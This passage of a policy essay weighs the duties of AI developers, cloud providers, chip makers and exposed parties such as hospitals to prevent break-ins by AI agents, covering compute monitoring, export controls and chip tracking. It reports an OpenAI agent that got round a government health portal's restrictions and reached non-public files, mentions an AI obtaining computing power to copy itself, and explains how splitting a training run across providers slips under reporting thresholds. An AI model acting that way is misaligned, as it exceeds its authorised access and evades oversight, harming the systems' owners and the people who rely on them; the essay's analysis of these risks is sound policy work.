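Critics of supplier duties can say that a chip maker is a remote cause of the break-in, that its product is neutral and, most seriously, that a duty would force it to police its customers. Cox's customers included hospitals, universities and military bases, where one account serves many people, so cutting off a single pirate could have disconnected a whole hospital. A cloud provider that shuts down a developer on suspicion might also cut off thousands of businesses that use the developer's models lawfully. The provider would be deciding whether its own customer had done wrong, perhaps while selling a competing model. Daniel Lyons (2026), in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, welcomes *Cox* for focusing liability on those most responsible for the harm. Developers might also rely on a supplier's checks instead of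 doing their own.

Suppliers profit from the activity that creates the risk, and the Harvard comment argues that companies have no incentive to reduce harm to outsiders while the harmful activity is profitable. Profit alone does not create a duty, since the developer's caterers make money too, but it is a better reason for asking suppliers to bear some of the cost of precautions. That reason is stronger when a supplier's profit depends on the developer's success. According to Garcia's complaint, Google received a note convertible into shares in return for its cloud services, and later paid $2.7 billion in a deal to license the developer's model and rehire its founders. Tech Justice Law, an organisation that supports such claims, sees the ruling as a path to suing technology giants that provide money and infrastructure for their partners' harmful products.

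The small number of suppliers weakens the comparison with ordinary shops. Ramakrishnan describes a few frontier developers, several of which partner closely with a small group of cloud providers. Twitter could say that ISIS was one user among billions, but a cloud provider whose largest customer is a frontier developer knows that customer's name, plans and public record. It also can't so easily assume that another supplier would have provided the same capacity.

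The critics are right about a chip maker that sold standard processors through a distributor and had no warning, but their case is weak when the supplier is a cloud provider that owns part of the developer, built a data centre to the developer's specifications and knows that the developer's agent has already attacked a network. Such a provider could fairly be expected to ask for evidence that the developer has dealt with the problem, and to stop supplying computing power for that agent if no evidence comes. It needn't repeat the developer's tests or judge every customer.

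## What cloud providers and chip makers are able to do

What a cloud provider can do about a dangerous AI agent depends on how much of its customers' work it can see and how precisely it can interrupt that work. A chip maker usually sells its chips long before anyone trains the agent, so most of its opportunities to act come before the sale.

### Four roles for cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using cloud providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as governments already use banks to detect money laundering. It sets out four roles for providers and assesses how feasible each one is.

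| Role | An example in the hospital case | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Stops thieves from copying the agent | Good enough against opportunists, but not against expert state hackers |
| Record keeper | Can tell investigators who rented the machines, and when | High, since providers already keep such records |
| Verifier | Checks who the developer is and whether it trained what it said it would | High for some facts and none for others |
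| Enforcer | Cuts off the developer's computing power | High for a whole account, but not for a single model |

In an emergency, a cloud provider can close a developer's account or slow its work down, because the provider controls the machines. But it can't tell a dangerous agent from the developer's other models without looking at the developer's code or data. If a hospital under attack reported the internet address the attack came from, the provider could look up which machine was using that address and shut it down. This requires no access to anyone's files, but it is only possible once the attack has begun.

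Heim and colleagues used Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, as their case study. Under the order, American cloud providers would have had to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. American developers had to report their own large training runs, but the order gave the government no way to check these reports, and Heim and colleagues wanted cloud providers to check them.

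President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized its proposed customer identification rules. Providers have the same abilities as before, but the main federal plan to make them use those abilities for safety is gone. The newer American rules on who may rent computing power come from export control, which has other aims.

### What a provider can see without opening customers' files

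A cloud provider knows a customer's name and payment details, which machines the customer has rented and for how long. It can also measure how much power the machines draw and how much data passes between them. Some providers record how hard each processor is working. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often already collected such data to make their services run better.

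These measurements can show what kind of work a customer is doing. In 2024 a frontier training run would probably have used tens of thousands of processors at a steady rate, with regular patterns of communication between them and little contact with the internet. Heim and colleagues cite researchers who trained software on records of more than 3,000 computing jobs. The software distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy.

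This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves and the jobs in a commercial data centre are much more varied. Even an error rate of 5% could be too high. If a provider checked 1,000 large jobs, including 10 training runs that it should report, the software would flag nine or 10 of those runs and about 50 other jobs. The provider would have to ask customers for an explanation before reporting anybody.

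The patterns also change with training methods, as Heim and colleagues expected. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, so part of the training resembles ordinary use of the model. A provider whose software had learned to recognise the training runs of 2024 might therefore miss a large run today. A customer could also disguise its work, although this would usually make the training slower and more expensive.

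Without the customer's cooperation, a provider can't see the training data or the code, or tell whether the developer ran a particular safety test. In the hospital case, the provider might know that the developer had used 20,000 chips for five months, but not whether anyone had tested what the agent does when it meets an obstacle, which matters far more to the patients.

Heim and colleagues suggest that, before supplying the computing power for a large training run, a cloud provider could require proof that the developer had notified the government. The provider could also require proof that an independent reviewer had accepted the developer's safety case. It would only have to check that the document was genuine, which it could do now if such reviewers existed.

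Chip makers and cloud providers can also offer confidential computing. Some processors, including Nvidia's H100, have a sealed area that hides code and data from the owner of the machine. The chip can also produce evidence of what ran inside. A developer might use this evidence to prove that it ran a certain test and got a certain result, without revealing the model. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated the technique for this purpose under commercial conditions. A customer could also use the sealed area to hide its work and choose not to prove anything about it.

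Traffic leaving the data centre may be more useful. Providers already meter it, sometimes for billing. If a developer tells its provider that a training run is isolated from the internet, and the machines start contacting outside networks, the provider could warn the developer without reading the data. Such warnings would be much less useful after release, when an agent may have good reasons to contact thousands of websites a day.

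### Calculating training compute

A provider can estimate the number of operations in a training run by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the time and the utilisation, which is the share of their top speed that the chips actually achieve. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40% utilisation:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

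10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁸) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 145 days

The provider knows the number of chips and the time from its billing records, but it has to guess the utilisation unless it takes measurements from the machines. If utilisation were actually 30%, the run would need about 193 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, and after 145 days it would have performed 7.5 × 10²⁵. The total is also an upper limit for any one model, since the customer might have trained ten small models.

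A developer that wants to avoid a reporting rule set at 10²⁶ operations could rent 20,000 chips from one provider for half the training time, then copy the half-trained model to a second provider and finish training there.

| | Chips | Days | Operations counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First provider | 20,000 | 72.5 | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Second provider | 20,000 | 72.5 | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Actual training run | 20,000 | 145 | 10²⁶ |

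Each provider counts correctly and finds the customer at half the threshold. Neither has anything to report.

Heim and colleagues recommend that providers monitor the rate of computing as well as the total. A provider could notice that a customer was using enough computing power to reach 10²⁶ operations in five months, and ask whether it was also renting machines elsewhere. The customer could lie, so comparing records between providers would be more reliable. But providers are competitors, and sharing details of their customers could breach confidentiality and competition law. A regulator that received records from all of them would avoid some of these problems, but it would hold a great deal of commercially sensitive information.

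Heim and colleagues also argue that splitting a run between providers becomes impractical for the largest models. A run of 10²⁷ operations would need more than ten providers for each to stay below the 10²⁶ threshold, and few companies have that much capacity to rent out. The argument is good for runs far above the threshold, but a run just above it could be split between two providers. The argument also doesn't help when a developer owns its data centres, because no independent provider is there to count the operations. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspection by a regulator for those cases.

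### Know-your-customer rules

Know-your-customer rules require banks to verify their clients' identities. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar rules for providers whose customers rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. Providers would verify these customers' identities, watch for fraud, keep records and report any that match a risk profile set by the government.

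Cloud providers could already check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Customers can fake much of the information they give when they open an account, so a provider might have to investigate who really owns a company, as banks do with high-risk clients. Investigating every customer this way would be expensive, but only a few rent that much computing power.

Identity checks would do little about the developer in the hospital case if it was a well-known company that had been careless, because the provider would already know who it was. They would be more useful against a group that hid behind a shell company. Egan and Heim also mention an AI model that tries to obtain computing power, for example to run copies of itself. A rule that customers must be real people or companies could stop it, but not if the rule covered only those renting enough machines to train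 a frontier model, because running a copy of an existing model takes far fewer.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In 2025 Microsoft investigated a customer without opening its files, after the *Guardian* reported on 6 August that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's terms of service forbid that use. An earlier review, which included interviews with dozens of employees, had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms. When Microsoft (2025) announced that finding in May, it added that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

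After the article appeared, Microsoft hired a law firm to review the matter again. The investigators used only Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages. They found that the ministry had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, and these findings supported parts of the *Guardian*'s account. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specific storage and AI services for the unit.

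So a provider can withdraw particular services without reading a customer's data, as Microsoft did about seven weeks after a precise allegation. Discovering the problem was harder. Microsoft's first review also relied on staff and documents, and it found no breach. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments. A duty to investigate specific warnings is therefore much more realistic than a duty to discover misuse unprompted.

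Some of the missing knowledge may have been inside the company. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites an Israeli newspaper report that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. Microsoft has since given employees a way to raise concerns anonymously and is tightening its checks before signing national-security contracts. Any cloud provider could take both steps without seeing more of its customers' data.

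The withdrawal may have changed little for the people under surveillance. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* mentions public reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. The Decoder notes that nobody examined the recordings, so it remains unclear exactly what the unit stored and how it used the data.

Microsoft had a forbidden use to look for. But a careless developer's bills look the same as a careful developer's, so the same kind of review would probably have found nothing wrong in the hospital case unless somebody had already complained about the agent.

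### What each duty would cost

| Duty of a cloud provider | Is it feasible? | Cost to privacy | Cost to competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify its largest customers | Now | Low, since most are companies | Checks are a greater burden on small providers |
| Record and estimate computing power | Now | Low, if the records stay secure | Low |
| Recognise large training runs | Now, with errors | Moderate, because usage patterns can expose a customer's methods | Small providers may lack the expertise |
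| Detect a run split between providers | Only if they share information | High, unless new technology protects the records | Competitors could learn about each other's customers |
| Confirm which data or tests a developer used | With new technology | Low if confidential computing works, high if staff read the code | Providers with older chips could lose business |
| Cut off an account | Now | Low | Lawful users lose service, and a provider could favour its own models |
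| Judge alone whether an agent is safe | Infeasible | Would require full access to the model | A provider could learn a competitor's secrets |

The loss of privacy may grow because governments can demand any records that exist. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Foreign customers might reasonably prefer a provider in a country that collects less. That would hurt American providers and move some of the riskiest work to places with less oversight.

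### What a chip maker controls after a sale

Egan and Heim point out that nobody can take back a chip once it has been exported. A chip maker can investigate a buyer before the sale and refuse the order. After the sale, the buyer can resell the chips, smuggle them into another country or rent them out to people the chip maker doesn't know.

Controls on sales to China have made tracking who uses its chips a practical problem for Nvidia, the leading AI chip maker. Tom's Hardware reports in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* that Nvidia's B300 processors turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, came under investigation for violations of US export controls.

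A chip maker with few competitors still has some influence after a sale, because its customers will want more chips. In November 2026 Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. It is unclear how well this has worked, but a chip maker could set safety conditions in the same way and, in principle, enforce them by refusing a customer's next order.

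### The rule on remote access

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them abroad. In May 2025 the US government warned that supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese firms could be a sign of military or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 goes further.

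According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a US rule requires an exporter to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, including Russia and Iran. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

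The exporter has to find out who the data centre's customers are. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the exporter should obtain records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping.

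A data centre that starts providing this much computing power to a Chinese company also needs authorisation, even for chips it installed earlier. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. Officials review applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

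The limit applies to all "linked" data centres together, meaning those that share work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading one customer across several connected sites. But two unconnected providers could apparently each rent the same company about 700 chips without needing a licence, so the splitting problem remains.

The government may also have exceeded its powers. The Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, and it had asked Congress for new authority. The House passed a bill to grant that authority, the Remote Access Security Act (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the existing statute supports the whole rule.

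If the rule survives, chip makers will have to learn about their customers' customers, which many would once have called impractical. But the checks cover ownership, which is much easier to establish than the safety of a company's models. The rule also harms competition, because data centres must tell a powerful supplier a good deal about whom they serve.

### Tracking chips and switching them off

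The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to check whether exported chips have reached forbidden destinations. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three possible methods: inspections, statements from companies, and signals from the chips.

The third method can use the time a signal takes to travel. A computer at a known location sends a message to the chip, which replies using a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away by fibre. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. A disconnected chip can't reply, so somebody would have to check its location in person.

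The industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. His account is still some evidence that location checks are feasible, although nobody has shown that they would work reliably on a large scale.

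The bill's wording leaves room for weaker methods. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce a requirement and accepts "periodic" inspections as one method. Rehman argues that inspections should be unannounced or at very short notice, since an owner who knows the date can move things before the inspectors arrive. That seems right, and the department could insist on it without any new technology.

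Remote disabling would go much further. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in "kill switch" would give hackers and hostile governments a single weakness to exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. He distinguished this from optional software that the owner controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone. These objections are serious, since the same kinds of chips may be running a hospital's systems, and someone who stole the means to disable them could do more damage than the agent. Cloud providers can already shut down their own machines more selectively, so a switch held by the chip maker would mainly help with smuggled chips or an uncooperative provider.

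| Duty of a chip maker | Is it feasible? | Main cost to privacy or competition |
|---|---|---|
| Check the direct buyer | Now | Low, though some sales are slower |
| Check who owns the buyer's customers | Now, if the buyer's records are honest | Data centres reveal their customers to a supplier |
| Verify where chips are | Inspections now, signals with new technology | Foreign buyers may choose chips that nobody tracks |
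| Disable chips remotely | With new technology | Buyers depend on a foreign company's restraint and security |
| Know what a customer is training | Infeasible without the owner's cooperation | Would expose the customer's work |

### Safety aims and security aims

Two other chip bills are before Congress. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act would press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to include both, along with the Chip Security Act, in the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

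Critics fear that such controls will help foreign competitors. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares the controls with the 1998 limits on satellite exports, which he voted for. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite example is a fair warning about buyers in countries that can choose between suppliers. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence against tracking because they come from a market that export controls had already closed to Nvidia's best chips.

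All these measures are mainly meant to keep computing power from China and other rivals, and their thresholds reflect that. At 40% utilisation, 750 chips performing 10¹⁵ operations a second each would take more than ten years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order. A limit that low makes sense for denying a rival useful capacity, but it is poorly suited to finding the most dangerous training runs.

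If the developer in the hospital case was an American company using an American data centre, the measures would also not stop it from releasing an agent it had never tested. Its ownership and the location of its chips would be acceptable, so it could comply with every export rule.

Governments could use the same checks to improve safety by adding questions. An exporter that already asks who owns a data centre's customers could also ask whether the data centre requires its largest customers to have an independent safety review. This would add little paperwork. But chip makers and most cloud providers can't judge the quality of a review, so the question would be useful only if the reviewers were competent.

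## What can be asked of people and organisations exposed to the risk

If neither the developer nor its suppliers prevent a break-in, the 1,000 hospitals have to rely on their own defences. But the hospitals didn't build the agent or ask for it, and many people would think it unfair to make potential victims do the work of preventing break-ins.

### Why exposed parties might have duties

An exposed party usually has more reason than anyone else to want the risk reduced. Young argues that garment workers have the strongest interest in ending sweatshop conditions and know things about them that outsiders don't. Young also cites research showing that employer-run monitoring schemes often fail, or even harm workers, when the workers have no real part in them. Similarly, a regulator that planned the hospitals' defences without asking their technicians might order an update that disables an old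 scanner.

Young adds that where workers aren't free to organise, they can meet their responsibility only if others publicise their complaints, put pressure on whoever is blocking them and give material help. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* describes Young's model as covering only those who take part in the unjust process, so an interest in safety isn't enough to make someone responsible. A hospital that buys software and postpones the updates arguably takes part in the process that leaves networks open to attack. A patient who arrives unconscious has as much at stake as anyone but takes no part in that process.

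A cost-based account can also assign the duty to exposed parties, as it did when a cheap update made the hospitals the least-cost avoiders.

The philosopher Carol Hay gives a different reason in *The Obligation to Resist Oppression* (2011), arguing that people's duty of self-respect requires them to resist their own oppression. In one of her examples, which Ashwini Vasanthakumar retells in *Standing up for yourself (and others)* (2023), the men operating a fairground ride stop it while a woman is hanging upside down and look up her dress. Afterwards she laughs it off. Hay argues that victims of harassment have some duty to themselves to resist it, for instance by confronting the harassers, though the burden of doing so can outweigh that duty. Men have a separate duty to women.

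This argument is hard to apply to the hospitals, because a break-in by an AI agent doesn't express contempt for anyone and a hospital has no self-respect to lose. Hay also allows a victim to resist only inwardly, by recognising that she deserves better, if open resistance would be dangerous or pointless, but inward resistance would not help the patients.

Vasanthakumar's own argument, in *Epistemic Privilege and Victims' Duties to Resist their Oppression* (2016), fits the case better. It bases victims' duties on the ordinary duty to help others. Victims often notice a wrong that bystanders miss, so they may be the only people able to raise the alarm, and they owe that warning mainly to other victims. The first hospital to find an agent in its network knows something that the other 999 don't, and it could tell them with very little effort. But the argument depends on the victim finding out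 first, and with AI agents the developer may know before the victim.

### Objections

Rebecca Hannah Smith argues in *The Morality of Resisting Oppression* that giving victims a duty to resist their oppression, as Hay does, blames them and puts the obligation "on the wrong shoulders". Hay accepts that the burden is unfair but holds that an unfair duty can still be a duty, and that its unfairness is another reason to end the oppression. Smith replies that the worst treatment can leave people unable to recognise it as wrong. Hay would excuse these victims from blame but still hold that they had failed in a duty. Smith thinks it makes more sense to say that victims have reasons to resist, which other reasons can outweigh, rather than a full duty.

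Smith's distinction also applies to organisations. Every hospital has a reason to improve its security, but at the rural hospital with one technician, the need for another nurse may outweigh it. A law that imposed the same security duty on all 1,000 hospitals would not let them make that judgement.

Exposed parties also lack information and influence. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that large business customers can have considerable influence over AI suppliers, but the hospitals aren't the developer's customers.

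Another objection is that duties on exposed parties take responsibility away from the companies that create the risk. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) gives the example of ChatGPT's notice telling users to check important information, which shifts verification from the company to its users. The paper also cites studies of the climate debate, in which talk about personal responsibility crowded out talk about political remedies because public attention is limited.

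Vasanthakumar answers that giving victims duties doesn't relieve anyone else of theirs, and that ignoring victims' role treats them as helpless. This is logically right, but Maitra and colleagues worry about what happens in practice. Their evidence mostly concerns individual consumers, and they accept that some users have professional duties, such as lawyers who must check the cases they cite. A hospital is more like these lawyers than like someone chatting with an app at home.

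### Protecting oneself and protecting others

Whether it is fair to require a precaution depends a good deal on whom it protects.

| Reason for the precaution | Example | Who is owed it? | Who could waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prudence | A woman updates her laptop so that she won't lose her photographs | Nobody | Nobody needs to |
| A duty to oneself | She protects her private letters because she thinks self-respect requires it | Herself | She could, at any time |
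| A duty to people in one's care | A hospital protects the system that records drug doses | The patients | At most, each patient for herself |

Many philosophers doubt that there are duties to oneself, because someone who can cancel a duty whenever she likes is hardly bound by it. Regulators can mostly leave that question open. They can advise a laptop owner and let her decide if she risks only her own photographs, but leaving the laptop unprotected is no longer only her own business if an intruder could use it to attack a hospital.

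A hospital can't treat its security as a purely private matter. It already had a duty to keep patients safe during power cuts, storms and attacks by ordinary criminals, and AI agents change what that duty requires. The objection that safety duties burden the wrong people is therefore much stronger for patients than for hospitals, which may be victims of an attack but are also responsible for protecting others. A hospital can still argue that it lacks the means, and that the developer should pay for the extra security its agent makes necessary.

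Software maintainers are hard to place in the table. They look after open-source programs, which anyone may use and copy, and many are unpaid. A hospital can depend on a program whose maintainer has never heard of the hospital. Somebody who gives away a program hasn't agreed to look after patients, and it would be odd if their generosity created an unlimited duty to make repairs. It seems more reasonable to ask that maintainers not conceal a serious flaw, and that they tell users if they can no longer look after the program.

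### What basic precautions can prevent

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The agency said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* explains that the attackers' tools often look for systems that anyone can reach from the internet and then try lists of weak passwords. The attackers weren't using new flaws, or even known ones that their victims had failed to patch.

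This is good evidence that exposed parties can do something useful. Even the rural hospital can change a default password. The NCSC's annual review also found familiar weaknesses behind most incidents. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through public-facing applications, remote services, phishing or misuse of valid accounts.

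But the NCSC was describing attackers looking for easy targets. A strong password may protect one hospital partly by sending the attacker to the next. An agent that needs data held in only one place can't move on, so it may keep trying, and basic precautions might be less effective against it.

Some organisations will also struggle with the basics. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* reports the NCSC's judgement that well-resourced organisations will gain most from defensive AI, while those with old technology and little money fall further behind. The agency also thinks organisations can't keep up with AI by finding and patching every flaw by hand. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, complained in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* that "we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap". That is a fair criticism of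 a profitable company, but if a public hospital has old computers because the government wouldn't pay for new ones, the government is responsible.

### The patching backlog

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos models so they can find flaws in important software before attackers do. Anthropic also scans open-source programs itself, reports flaws to the maintainers and keeps a public ledger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* includes a breakdown of the ledger on 2 November by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck.

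| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about, so the share of all discovered flaws that have been fixed is a poor measure of what they can do. Garrity uses this measure in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), comparing the 217 fixes with all 37,966 flaws that Anthropic reports having found, and calls the result a "staggering failure". On those figures, the share fixed is about 0.6%.

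KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked the figures against Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws with a published fix, including those whose maintainers never answered the report. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, so maintainers had fixed about 12% of them. Many maintainers had also had little time to respond. The ledger grew by 4,613 entries in the 55 days between 8 September and 2 November, while a new flaw usually becomes public after 90 days.

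The backlog of unpatched flaws in open-source software is still growing. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reported in June that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 flaws, or 6%. By November they had patched 12%, but the number waiting had grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

Maintainers have to check each report before they can fix anything, and some reports are wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine still awaited assessment. Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software but had reviewed only about 6,000. It sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing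 Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

With enough staff, the same kind of work can be much faster. Mozilla used a Mythos model to examine one version of its Firefox browser and patched 271 flaws, more than the ledger lists as fixed in all the open-source projects together. KIberblick's small scanning service checks every finding before contacting a maintainer and supplies proof. KIberblick reports that 80% of its 120 findings have been fixed. Both KIberblick and VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, have a commercial interest in these comparisons, but the results suggest that the backlog depends at least as much on who checks the findings as on how hard maintainers work.

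A duty to fix every reported flaw quickly would be unreasonable for most maintainers. It could also make software less safe by taking time away from the most dangerous flaws. Garrity found that attackers had used only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, although they may use others later.

### The Medicare portal

A real event in June 2026 closely resembled the hospital case. During an internal test, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. An Australian government website with statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent got round the restrictions and reached non-public files, even though the portal had security measures. The government says that the agent also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI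 found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

The agent got in on 18 June, and apparently nobody knew until OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August. The government didn't know for another 30 days, until OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal on 10 September. The agency informed Australia's cyber security authorities five days later, on 15 September.

During the first period, the government might have detected the breach itself, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has asked investigators to find out why it didn't (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). During the next 30 days, the government would have found out fastest if OpenAI had told it. OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Some checking was reasonable, but the company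 could have sent a provisional warning on the first day. If a similar agent had been changing drug doses in a hospital, patients could have died during a month's wait for a complete account.

Vasanthakumar's argument about knowledge therefore supports a duty on OpenAI, because the company was the one that knew. OpenAI also had a stronger reason to warn the government than a fellow victim would, because its own agent had broken in.

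The government didn't handle the warning well either. A minister admitted that OpenAI had written to a public mailbox that staff checked only once a day and that often received hoaxes (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). An organisation that wants early warnings has to give people somewhere to send them and make sure somebody competent reads them. Almost any government agency and most hospitals could do this.

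### What exposed parties need, and who owes it to them

| What they need | What would be enough | Who should provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | A prompt message to a security contact, followed by details | The developer, once it learns that its agent has broken in |
| Time | A chance to install a fix before the flaw becomes public | Whoever found the flaw |
| Money | Staff to check reports and install updates | Governments and developers |
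| Tools | Models that help to confirm and repair flaws, not only find them | Developers that have them |

The developer has a duty to warn the people exposed to the risk because it created the risk and knows about it. The warning also has to be usable. A maintainer working alone who receives thousands of unchecked reports may not find an important one in time. Whoever sends the reports should check them first, unless the maintainer has asked for unchecked reports and so accepted the extra work.

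It is hard to say who should pay for the extra security that AI makes necessary. Suppose a hospital should have been spending $5,000 a year on basic security against ordinary criminals, and AI agents raise the reasonable amount to $20,000. Developers could owe the hospital at most the extra $15,000. If the hospital had been spending nothing, it or the government that funds it is responsible for the missing $5,000. A single developer is unlikely to have caused the whole increase, so a levy on all developers would be easier to defend than charging one.

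People and organisations exposed to the risk already receive some help. A £2.4 million British government fund offers small businesses 75% off a basic security certificate, and the government's Early Warning service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected break-ins in a year. Anthropic works with a project that helps open-source maintainers sort through reports (Help Net Security's *Anthropic*, 2026). Since October, maintainers and critical infrastructure operators have also been able to apply for access to Anthropic's strongest models with fewer restrictions on defensive work (CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*).

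Anthropic's help is voluntary, so it can decide who receives the help and when it ends. If developers owe some of this help, a hospital they refuse has grounds for complaint and doesn't have to compete for a favour. Free access to a model is also of little use to a hospital with nobody to run it, and it could turn the hospital into a paying customer of a company whose products add to the risk.

A developer that paid for a hospital's better defences would still have its own duties to the patients. Without that help, the hospital still has to do what it can already afford, such as changing default passwords, keeping paper records ready and telling other hospitals about a break-in.

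## Dividing duties among several actors

The developer, the deployer, the cloud provider and the hospitals can each help prevent a break-in, so all of them may have duties at once. Somebody still has to decide who does what, and who steps in when one of them fails.

### How 272 experts divided responsibility

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries a broader version of this question in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously and may revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. The study ran in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and the reasons people had given.

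The experts considered seven types of actor and 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For each risk, they rated every actor's responsibility from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible), and its vulnerability on a similar scale. They rated only risks they knew about, which left between 34 and 163 experts per risk. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and most were exactly on it. (The paper sets "most" at over 60% in its methods section and at over 50% in a supplement.)

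General-purpose developers received median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards bodies) received the same ratings for most risks, while people affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3. Users and affected people received vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, while developers usually received 3 or 4.

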